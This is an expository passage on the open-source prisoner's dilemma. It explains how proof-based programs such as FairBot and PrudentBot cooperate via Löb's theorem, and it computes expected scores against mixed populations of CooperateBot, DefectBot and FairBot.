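# Choosing an open-source prisoner's dilemma program against a mixed population of opponents

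## The game, the programs and the mixed population

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the version with prison sentences.

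In the open-source prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. The two programs read each other's source code, and each then cooperates or defects on its player's behalf. A player who knew the opposing program in advance could write a program to suit it. The choice is harder when the player must choose one program before the opponent is drawn at random from a mixed population. Some programs in this population always cooperate, some always defect, and some cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will.

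### The one-shot game

Four payoffs define the game: T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. Here T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = -1. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same values in its experiments.

| Payoff to the player choosing the row | Other cooperates | Other defects |
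|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 2 | S = -1 |
| Defect | T = 3 | P = 0 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting pays 3 and cooperating pays 2. If the other player defects, defecting pays 0 and cooperating pays -1. Defection pays 1 more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation, and mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone). Two players who follow this reasoning get 0 each, while mutual cooperation would have paid them 2 each.

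With these numbers, a player's payoff is 3 if the other player cooperates and 0 otherwise, minus 1 if the player itself cooperates. Other papers use different values. Critch's (2016) *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* sets T, R, P and S to 3, 2, 1 and 0, and Oesterheld's (2022) *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* sets them to 4, 3, 1 and 0. Defection is dominant whenever T > R > P > S, which holds in all three cases, but average payoffs over a population depend on the actual sizes of the values.

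The argument for defection compares a player's two options while holding the other player's action fixed. This comparison is right when neither player can see what the other will do, but not when a player is choosing a program that the opponent will read.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, built on an observation he traces to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare with themselves. In his example, two programmers must each decide whether to give the public some of their private disk space. Each would prefer to keep their own space closed while the other shares. A programmer could submit a one-line program that opens the space or leaves it closed, or a program that reads the other program before deciding.

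The simplest program of the second sort cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code = CliqueBot's code:
        return C
    return D
```

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit J. V. Howard with introducing the idea in 1988 and Tennenholtz with formalising it, but Oesterheld finds the same program in a 1984 paper by R. Preston McAfee. Howard and McAfee had to show that a program can refer to its own full text, which it can do through a technique called quining.

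Tennenholtz's own contribution was to treat the submission of programs as a game. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could score higher by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium in which both cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program, even one that differs by a single character, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most P = 0. Mutual cooperation, which no equilibrium of the original game supports, therefore becomes stable without repeated play, reputation or outside enforcement.

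Mutual cooperation is not the only stable result. Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, because no program can score above 0 against one that always defects. Tennenholtz proved more generally that program equilibria can deliver any payoffs the players could reach by independently randomising their actions, provided each player gets at least what the other could hold them down to, which is 0 in this game. For instance, in one program equilibrium each player cooperates half the time and has an expected payoff of 1. The concept establishes that cooperation is possible but does not determine which program a player should submit.

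CliqueBot is also a poor candidate for a varied population. Critch points out that two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one contains an added irrelevant comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of approved source codes, but somebody would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it. Nakayama generalised Howard's program to one that recognises similar programs as kin, which gives it more potential partners. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, likewise describe Tennenholtz's equilibria as "very brittle" and look for programs that treat opponents alike if they behave alike.

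In a population that contains no exact copy of it, CliqueBot defects every time. It scores 3 against a program that always cooperates and 0 against one that always defects. It also scores 0 against programs that cooperate only if they can prove that their opponent will cooperate, because they find no such proof and defect. CliqueBot therefore gets the same results as a program that ignores its opponent's code and always defects.

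### The four programs

A more flexible program would base its move on what the opponent will do rather than on how the opponent's code looks. It could simulate the opponent, but if the opponent also simulates it, each simulation starts another and neither program ever reaches an answer. Barasz and colleagues instead have the program search for a mathematical proof about what its opponent will do. Two of the four programs below work this way, and the other two ignore the opponent.

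```
CooperateBot(opponent):
    return C

DefectBot(opponent):
    return D

FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        return C
    return D

PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent defects against DefectBot":
        return C
    return D
```

PA is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because source code can be encoded as a number, statements about what a program does can be written as statements of arithmetic, and PA can prove some of them. PA+1 adds the axiom that PA is free of contradiction. PrudentBot needs PA+1 for its second test because PA alone cannot prove that a search for proofs in PA will fail.

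CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. PrudentBot requires that proof and a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It therefore defects against any opponent that cooperates with DefectBot, including CooperateBot.

A program exploits an opponent by defecting while the opponent cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. DefectBot meets this definition because it never cooperates, and CliqueBot meets it because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which make the same move. FairBot and PrudentBot meet it as long as PA proves only true statements, because each cooperates only after proving that the opponent will. CooperateBot does not meet it, because it cooperates with every opponent,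 including those that defect.

As written, FairBot and PrudentBot are idealisations, because no computer can search through every possible proof. Oesterheld notes that FairBot in this form "is not actually a computer program in the usual sense". DupocBot, the runnable version of FairBot, stops at a fixed proof length. The table below shows the results of the sixteen pairings under the unlimited definitions. Each cell gives the row program's action, then the column program's action, then the row program's payoff.

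| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C: 2 | C, D: -1 | C, C: 2 | C, D: -1 |
| **DefectBot** | D, C: 3 | D, D: 0 | D, D: 0 | D, D: 0 |
| **FairBot** | C, C: 2 | D, D: 0 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C: 3 | D, D: 0 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |

Most of these cells follow directly from the definitions. For example, DefectBot never cooperates, so no sound system can prove that it does, and FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against it. The pairings among FairBot and PrudentBot are less obvious. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, by a result in logic called Löb's theorem, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and it looks as though neither could find such a proof. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face this question without hints,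 himself included, got it wrong at first. Duclaux and colleagues have since machine-checked the cells involving CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot for every sufficiently large limit on proof length, and their results match the FairBot entries here.

FairBot's row and PrudentBot's row differ in one cell. Against CooperateBot, FairBot cooperates and scores 2, while PrudentBot defects and scores 3.

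### Choosing a program and acting on its code

The player chooses a program knowing at most the make-up of the population, and cannot revise the program afterwards. An opponent is then drawn at random, and the program receives that opponent's code and outputs an action. Because the program can act differently against different opponents, the player is in effect choosing a rule that assigns an action to every possible opponent.

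Distinguishing these moments explains why the dominance argument fails. If FairBot's action were already settled, a player facing it would gain 1 point by defecting. But FairBot's action depends on the player's code, which it reads. Submitting DefectBot instead of PrudentBot avoids the 1-point loss from cooperating but gives up the 3 points from FairBot's cooperation, so the player's score falls from 2 to 0. Critch points out that the timing is odd. A program benefits from its cooperative move because the opponent reads its code and predicts that move, and this happens before the program outputs it.

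### What "best" means

No program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues argue that for any program X, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X, and X would do worse against that opponent than some alternative would. A claim that one program is best therefore has to specify the opponents and how common they are.

Here the best program is the one with the highest expected score over the draw. Let c, d and f be the shares of CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot in the population, adding up to 1. The expected score of a program X is then

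E(X) = c × (X's payoff against CooperateBot) + d × (X's payoff against DefectBot) + f × (X's payoff against FairBot).

This standard differs from equilibrium, which asks whether two players who both choose freely would each stay with their choice. Oesterheld shows that any pairing of FairBot and a slightly generalised PrudentBot is a program equilibrium, since the best anyone can get against either is mutual cooperation. Equilibrium therefore gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The reason comes from the presence of CooperateBot in the population. Two players who both choose well would not include CooperateBot, because a player who knew the opponent was CooperateBot would defect. Duclaux and colleagues, who study equilibria, keep their set of available programs small because adding strictly dominated programs leaves its equilibria unchanged. Adding such programs to a population, however,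 can change everyone's average, even if submitting them was a bad choice.

Maximizing expected score also differs from winning matches. DefectBot never scores less than its opponent, and it beats CooperateBot 3 to -1. It draws 0–0 with FairBot, while two FairBots draw 2–2, which gives each player 2 more points than the 0–0 draw.

### What a population adds

A player with a single known partner could choose the program with the highest payoff in that partner's column of the table. Against FairBot, three of the four programs tie for the highest payoff at 2, and against DefectBot, three tie at 0. Against CooperateBot, DefectBot and PrudentBot share the top payoff of 3. In a mixed population, one program has to face all these types, and each payoff is weighted by how often that type turns up, so a gain against one type can make up for a loss against another.

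A mixed population may also include opponents whose code checks how a program treats third parties. PrudentBot does this, because its second test checks how the opponent treats DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues describe a perverse variant, TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot. Another programmer might write one that defects against any program that defects against CooperateBot. A program that exploits CooperateBot gains 1 more than it would by cooperating, but whenever it met an opponent of this last kind, it would get 0 from mutual defection instead of 2 from mutual cooperation.

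The shares c, d and f can change over time. Duclaux and colleagues simulate populations in which programs meet at random and a program's share grows when it scores above the average. Each time CooperateBot is exploited, it scores -1 instead of 2. If this brings its score below the population average, its share shrinks under this rule, and matches against CooperateBot, the only opponent against which PrudentBot outscores FairBot, become less common.

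## How PrudentBot tells unconditional from conditional cooperators

PrudentBot scores 1 point more against CooperateBot than FairBot does. To do this without losing FairBot's cooperation, it has to distinguish a program that always cooperates from one that cooperates only because it can prove that PrudentBot will. Checking only whether the opponent will cooperate gives the same answer for both. PrudentBot's solution builds on the theorem that allows two FairBots to cooperate.

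### Löb's theorem

Let φ be a statement of arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement that PA proves φ. A proof is a finite string of symbols and so has a number as its code, which makes □φ a statement of arithmetic too. PA can therefore prove things about what PA proves. The notation PA ⊢ φ means that PA does prove φ. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, is:

**If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.**

In words, if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA also proves φ. PA therefore proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for the statements φ that it proves anyway. This may be surprising, since the implication means only that PA doesn't prove φ if φ is false.

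The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add to PA the axiom that φ is false. The enlarged system proves that PA does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true, contradicting the new axiom. If PA does not prove φ, adding the axiom that φ is false cannot produce a contradiction, so the enlarged system also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent. Since PA contradicts the axiom that φ is false, PA proves φ.

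Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. The online post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* points out that "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is such a sentence, since it is true exactly when PA proves it.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Vladimir Slepnev first proved that FairBot cooperates with itself. Barasz and colleagues reproduce his proof and add a version for two FairBots with different source code, which does not rely on the two making the same move. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of these lines:

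```
1.  (□A → B) and (□B → A)
2.  (□A and □B) → (A and B)
3.  □(A and B) → (□A and □B)
4.  □(A and B) → (A and B)
5.  A and B
```

Line 1 restates the two programs' source code. FairBot 2 cooperates if PA proves that FairBot 1 cooperates with it, which is □A → B, and FairBot 1 cooperates if PA proves the same of FairBot 2, which is □B → A. Line 2 combines these two conditions. Line 3 holds because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3 and has the form □φ → φ, with "A and B" as φ, so Löb's theorem gives line 5. Since PA proves both A and B, each program's search succeeds and both cooperate.

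Nothing in lines 1 to 4 assumes that either program cooperates. This is how the proof avoids the apparent circularity.

The two programs cooperate because each acts on a proof of cooperation. Mutual defection looks just as self-consistent at first, because their code makes both programs defect if they find no proof. Two programs that instead defect if they prove that the opponent defects, and cooperate otherwise, would both defect. The same five lines prove this, with A and B now standing for defection.

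The argument depends only on what the programs do, so two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that they also cooperate when they search for proofs in systems that contradict each other, one assuming that PA is consistent and the other that it is not, because the argument requires only PA, which both systems contain. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, treats the result as a proof of concept, since programs can be transparent to one another in ways people cannot.

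### Why FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot

CooperateBot's code returns C for any input, so PA proves in a few steps that it cooperates with FairBot. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

A more elaborate condition on the same information would not help. Barasz and colleagues prove this for modal agents, programs whose action depends only on what is provable about the opponent's moves against the program itself and against a fixed list of simpler programs. A modal agent with an empty list has rank 0. Each rank 0 agent has a formula F(p) and cooperates if and only if that formula is true, where p is the statement "my opponent cooperates with me" and appears only inside the provability operator □. FairBot has rank 0, and its formula is □p. PrudentBot does not have rank 0, because its action also depends on what is provable about the opponent's move against DefectBot.

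Their Theorem 4.10 states that if X is a modal agent of rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. The proof is short:

1. Against CooperateBot, p is provably true. X therefore cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if F(true) holds.
2. Against FairBot, p is the statement "FairBot cooperates with X". By FairBot's definition, this is equivalent to □(X cooperates with FairBot). X therefore cooperates with FairBot if and only if F(□(X cooperates with FairBot)) holds.
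3. By assumption, PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA can also verify that proof, so it proves □(X cooperates with FairBot). The input to F in step 2 is then provably true as well.
4. Both conditions have become F(true), so X's cooperation with FairBot implies its cooperation with CooperateBot.

The assumption in step 3 is exactly what FairBot requires before it cooperates. Any rank-0 modal agent that gets FairBot to cooperate must therefore cooperate with CooperateBot, so no such agent can both score 3 against CooperateBot and score 2 against FairBot.

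The theorem does not cover programs that compare text. A programmer could add a line to FairBot that defects if the opponent's code is exactly CooperateBot's, but this line would be as brittle as CliqueBot. Modal agents avoid this weakness because they treat any two programs with provably identical behaviour alike. To exploit CooperateBot while keeping FairBot's cooperation, a modal agent has to check how its opponent would act against a third program.

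### PrudentBot against each opponent

PrudentBot tells unconditional from conditional cooperators by testing, in PA+1, whether the opponent defects against DefectBot. It also tests, in PA, whether the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. The table shows each opponent's results on both tests.

| Opponent | Cooperation test | DefectBot test | PrudentBot's action | PrudentBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
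| CooperateBot | pass | fail | D | 3 |
| DefectBot | fail | pass | D | 0 |
| FairBot | pass | pass | C | 2 |
| PrudentBot | pass | pass | C | 2 |

CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 cannot prove that it defects (assuming, as throughout, that PA and PA+1 are sound and so prove no false statements). DefectBot passes the DefectBot test, since PA proves directly from its code that it defects, but it fails the cooperation test because PA cannot prove the false claim that it cooperates.

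FairBot passes the DefectBot test because it cooperates with DefectBot only if it finds a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and no such proof exists if PA is consistent. PA can verify that FairBot passes this test, so within PA, PrudentBot's rule for FairBot reduces to "cooperate if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with me". FairBot likewise cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with it. These two rules have the form of line 1 of the earlier proof for two FairBots, and the remaining lines follow unchanged, so FairBot also passes the cooperation test.

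The same reasoning applies when PrudentBot plays against itself. PrudentBot, too, would need a proof that DefectBot cooperates before cooperating with it, so PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore passes its own DefectBot test, and mutual cooperation follows by Löb's theorem.

The DefectBot test plays no part in making PrudentBot unexploitable, because the cooperation test is enough for that.

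### Why the DefectBot test needs PA+1

FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, but if PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires assuming that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's theorem, but PA+1 has it as an axiom.

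If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, FairBot and PrudentBot itself would fail the DefectBot test. This weaker version would still score 3 by exploiting CooperateBot, but it and FairBot would defect against each other, as would two copies of it. Against the four programs in the table, it would score no better than DefectBot.

One can check such claims without searching for proofs. Barasz and colleagues used a program that computes the outcome of any match between modal agents using Kripke semantics, which evaluates statements about provability at a series of levels. At level 0, every statement of the form □φ is true, as it would be if PA were inconsistent. At each higher level, □φ is true if φ is true at all lower levels. Each statement eventually settles on one value, which is its actual truth value. PA proves the statements that are true at every level, PA+1 proves those true from level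 1 upwards, and PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, proves those true from level 2 upwards.

| Statement | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above | Weakest of these systems that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true | PA |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true | PA |
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | false | true | true | PA+1 |
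| PrudentBot defects against DefectBot | false | true | true | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot | false | false | true | PA+2 |

For example, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if □(DefectBot cooperates) is true. This statement is true at level 0, where every □ statement is true, but false at every later level because "DefectBot cooperates" is false at level 0. The last row needs PA+2 because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot only if a search in PA+1 fails. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), the workshop version of the work, describes its programs as consulting an oracle that reports whether a statement is provable. It notes that for any two programs it defines, some system in the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on settles both moves.

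### What the DefectBot test measures and where it errs

A player would like to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the player's own program defected. PrudentBot instead checks how the opponent treats one particular program that always defects. These two questions have the same answer for CooperateBot and for FairBot, but the answers can differ for other programs.

PrudentBot cooperates with a program that defects if its opponent's code is DefectBot's and cooperates with everyone else. The program passes both of PrudentBot's tests, because PA proves that it cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore scores 2, but it could have scored 3 by defecting, because the program would have cooperated anyway. Even a DefectBot with an added comment would score 3, since its code would no longer match. PrudentBot does no better here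 than FairBot. The program also scores 2 against PrudentBot, whereas CooperateBot scores -1. A programmer who expected to meet many PrudentBots could avoid that loss by adding this one-line exception to an otherwise unconditional cooperator.

The test can also reject programs that cooperate conditionally. Oesterheld considers a version of FairBot that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. The random element stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. But it also makes this FairBot sometimes cooperate with DefectBot. PA+1 therefore cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. With ε = 0.05, PrudentBot then scores 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 on average, instead of the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. Oesterheld fixes this by requiring only a proof that the opponent defects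 against DefectBot with probability at least θ. Both programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 - ε, so a threshold of 0.9 works when ε = 0.05.

A deterministic program can fail the test as well. A reply to another online post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This program cannot be exploited, and it cooperates with its own copies. But the statement "it defects against DefectBot" is false at levels 0 and 1 and true from level 2 up, so PA+1 does not prove it. PrudentBot therefore defects against the program, and both get 0.

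A stronger system in the DefectBot test would fix that case. Barasz and colleagues note that using PA+2 or higher there lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe. No choice of system works for every program, though. They define a series of programs called WaitFairBot, which look for proof of cooperation in higher and higher systems. They state that for any modal agent that defects against DefectBot, there is a point in the series past which it fails to reach mutual cooperation with every WaitFairBot. They only outline the proof.

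PrudentBot loses 1 point when it cooperates with an opponent it could have exploited, since it gets 2 instead of 3. It loses 2 points when it defects against a conditional cooperator that would have cooperated with it, since it gets 0 instead of 2. A player unsure of the population therefore has more reason to worry about a DefectBot test that is too strict than about one that is too lenient, unless disguised unconditional cooperators are more than twice as common as the conditional cooperators that a stricter test would reject.

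Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot as good enough for the opponents one might expect, which either ignore predictions about others or depend on them in a sensible way. They do not expect programs such as TrollBot or JustBot, which judge an opponent by its treatment of a third program, to arise naturally, but they offer no data on which programs do. The program with the DefectBot exception is a plausible opponent, since anyone who wanted to cooperate widely but not with an obvious defector might write it.

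### Designs that ask about the program's own defection

Several later proposals drop DefectBot and directly test what the opponent would do if it could prove that it faced defection. Two of them appear in the discussion under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post about a FairBot that cooperates if PA proves "if PA proves that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". This condition is equivalent to the original FairBot's.

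One commenter found the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked" and proposed SharkBot, which adds a condition to this FairBot. SharkBot defects if PA proves that the opponent would cooperate even if PA proved that SharkBot defects. It therefore correctly defects against the program that makes an exception for DefectBot, because that program would cooperate with a defecting SharkBot. PrudentBot defects unless it can show that its opponent's cooperation is conditional, whereas SharkBot's added condition makes it defect only if it can show that the cooperation is unconditional. Another commenter preferred SharkBot because it would be less likely to defect against a capable opponent by mistake if it ran out of time before finding a proof.

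SharkBot's proposer was "pretty sure" that it would cooperate with itself and with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, but gave no proof. If its conditions refer to unlimited proof search in PA, Theorem 4.10 rules this combination out. The theorem applies because SharkBot consults no third program, and Barasz and colleagues show that an agent can refer to its own action and still be a modal agent. If SharkBot defects against CooperateBot, PA cannot prove that it cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot defects. SharkBot cooperates only if a certain proof does not exist, and PA cannot prove that any given statement lacks a proof in PA, which is also why PA+1 was necessary.

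The post's author proposed a related PrudentBot, which cooperates if PA proves both that the opponent would cooperate given a proof that PrudentBot cooperates and that it would defect given a proof that PrudentBot defects. This design runs into the same difficulty against FairBot. Given a proof that PrudentBot defects, FairBot defects only if there is no proof that PrudentBot also cooperates, and ruling out such a proof requires PA to be consistent within the hypothetical case. He wrote that this "seems fatal" for the design.

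A further design uses two proof systems, a weak one, W, and a strong one, S:

```
TwoSystemBot(opponent):
    if W proves "opponent cooperates with TwoSystemBot":
        return D
    if S proves "opponent cooperates with TwoSystemBot":
        return C
    return D
```

The program relies on the idea that proving conditional cooperation takes a stronger system than proving unconditional cooperation. With PA as W and PA+1 as S, it is unexploitable and exploits CooperateBot for a payoff of 3. It also exploits the cooperator that defects only against DefectBot. Two copies of the program cooperate with each other. PA+1 can prove that each copy cooperates, but PA cannot, because each cooperates only if a search in PA fails.

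TwoSystemBot and FairBot defect against each other. If FairBot cooperated, it would have found a proof that TwoSystemBot cooperates, and PA could confirm this by checking FairBot's finite run. W would then prove that FairBot cooperates, and TwoSystemBot would defect, so FairBot would have proved something false. FairBot therefore finds no such proof, and the same argument holds if it searches in any stronger sound system. PrudentBot also fails to find the proof it needs. TwoSystemBot scores 3, 0, 0 and 0 against CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, exactly as DefectBot does, and outscores DefectBot only against programs of its own kind.

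The argument depends on W having no limit on proof length. If W could search only through short proofs, FairBot's run might be too long for it to check, while S could still find the longer proof. The designer suggested such a version but did not work out the lengths. For the original PrudentBot, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) also listed as an open problem whether a version with a limit on proof length exists.

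## Expected scores against a fixed mixture of three types

PrudentBot scores 3 against CooperateBot, 0 against DefectBot and 2 against FairBot. Barasz and colleagues proved the match results that give these scores but did not average the scores over a population. All the scores, leads and thresholds below are new calculations from their results.

### The four score formulas

The table gives each program's payoffs as letters, then its expected score in general and with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = -1.

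| Program | From CooperateBot | From DefectBot | From FairBot | Expected score | In numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | R | S | R | cR + dS + fR | 2c - d + 2f |
| DefectBot | T | P | P | cT + dP + fP | 3c |
| FairBot | R | P | R | cR + dP + fR | 2c + 2f |
| PrudentBot | T | P | R | cT + dP + fR | 3c + 2f |

The share d is missing from three of the numerical formulas because P is 0. DefectBots still lower every program's score, since a larger d means a smaller c + f. The shares add up to 1, so FairBot's score equals 2 - 2d and CooperateBot's equals 2 - 3d. Both programs get 2 against either CooperateBot or FairBot, so their scores depend only on d. DefectBot and PrudentBot do better against CooperateBot than against FairBot, so their scores also depend on how the rest of the population is split between those two.

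PrudentBot's row combines the best entries of two others. It has DefectBot's payoff against CooperateBot and FairBot's payoff against FairBot.

### Why no program scores higher

Let X be any program at all, including one that chooses its action at random.

1. CooperateBot cooperates whatever X does. X gets T by defecting and R by cooperating, so it gets at most T.
2. DefectBot defects whatever X does. X gets P by defecting and S by cooperating, so it gets at most P.
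3. To get T from FairBot, X would have to defect while FairBot cooperates. This never happens, because FairBot is unexploitable. The remaining payoffs are R, P and S, so X gets at most R. If X sometimes defects at random, PA cannot prove that it cooperates. FairBot then defects, and X gets at most P.
4. Weighting these three limits by the shares gives E(X) ≤ cT + dP + fR.

The right-hand side is PrudentBot's score. PrudentBot is therefore a best choice for every mixture of the three types, and a player who can submit it does not need to know c, d or f.

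Only step 3 depends on how programs read each other's source code. The same limit of R makes two FairBots a program equilibrium. In a mixed population, however, this limit applies only to matches against FairBot, and a program must also get T against CooperateBot to reach the top score.

PrudentBot reaches the limit in every match, so its advantage does not depend on averaging. A player who disliked risk, or who cared only about the worst possible result, could not do better with another program either. The exact payoffs do not matter, because the proof uses only the ranking T > R > P > S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes payoffs that only rank the outcomes from payoffs that also measure how much better one outcome is than another, and the proof needs only the first kind.

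Other programs can tie with PrudentBot. The brittle version of FairBot, which has an added line telling it to defect against CooperateBot's exact code, also scores 3c + 2f here. This is because every unconditional cooperator in this population has that code, and FairBot can prove that the added line doesn't affect its own match with the brittle version.

The result still holds when the population also includes PrudentBots. PrudentBot is unexploitable, so no program gets more than R from it, and another PrudentBot gets exactly R. More generally, PrudentBot remains a best choice when we add any type against which it scores as much as any program could.

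### How large the lead is

Subtracting the formulas gives PrudentBot's lead over each of the other programs.

| PrudentBot's lead over | In general | In numbers | Zero when |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | c(T - R) + d(P - S) | c + d | every opponent is FairBot |
| DefectBot | f(R - P) | 2f | there are no FairBots |
| FairBot | c(T - R) | c | there are no CooperateBots |

Barasz and colleagues object that FairBot "wastes utility by cooperating even with CooperateBot". The last row shows that this waste averages c points per match, or 0.05 points if 5% of opponents are CooperateBots.

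PrudentBot's lead over DefectBot is the value of getting FairBot to cooperate. An online post announcing the work of Barasz and colleagues describes an earlier program, Masquerade, that had almost all the properties they wanted. It could not be exploited, it cooperated with itself and it defected against CooperateBot, but it did not cooperate with the original FairBot. Masquerade therefore scores 3c against the three types, the same as DefectBot and 2f less than PrudentBot.

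PrudentBot outscores the best of the other three programs by the smaller of c and 2f. CooperateBot can be left out of this comparison because FairBot never scores below it. The gap is largest, at two thirds of a point per match, when there are no DefectBots and two thirds of the population are CooperateBots. FairBot and DefectBot then both score 2, and PrudentBot scores about 2.67. The gap is zero if the population has no CooperateBots or no FairBots.

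The philosopher Peter Danielson found a similar gap between two earlier designs, which are compared in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. David Gauthier's constrained maximization cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return, and defects otherwise. Danielson's reciprocal cooperation adds the condition that the other player would defect if the reciprocal cooperator defected. Danielson wrote programs that approximate both. They do equally well against unconditional defectors and constrained maximizers, but against unconditional cooperators reciprocal cooperation gets T and constrained maximization gets R. In a population of these three types, reciprocal cooperation's expected score would be higher by the share of unconditional cooperators times T - R, which is also PrudentBot's lead over FairBot.

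### Two worked populations

Population A has many CooperateBots, with c = 0.5, d = 0.3 and f = 0.2. Each entry in the table is a payoff multiplied by a share.

| Program | From CooperateBot | From DefectBot | From FairBot | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.3 × -1 = -0.3 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 1.1 |
| DefectBot | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 1.5 |
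| FairBot | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 1.4 |
| PrudentBot | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 1.9 |

Population B has the same share of DefectBots but many more FairBots: c = 0.2, d = 0.3 and f = 0.5.

| Program | From CooperateBot | From DefectBot | From FairBot | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.3 × -1 = -0.3 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 1.1 |
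| DefectBot | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.6 |
| FairBot | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 1.4 |
| PrudentBot | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 1.6 |

PrudentBot comes first in both populations, but DefectBot falls from second place in A to last in B. Between A and B, 30% of the population changes from CooperateBots to FairBots. DefectBot scores 3 points less against each of these opponents, which lowers its average score by 0.9. PrudentBot scores only 1 point less against each, because it cooperates with FairBots, so its average falls by 0.3. The scores of CooperateBot and FairBot don't change, since d is the same in both populations.

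In population B, even CooperateBot outscores DefectBot, although it gets -1 whenever the two meet. DefectBot scores 2 points less than CooperateBot against FairBot, but 1 point more against each of the other two types. If f is the fraction of FairBots, CooperateBot's expected score minus DefectBot's is 3f - 1, so CooperateBot does better whenever FairBots make up more than a third of the population.

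### Choosing between FairBot and DefectBot

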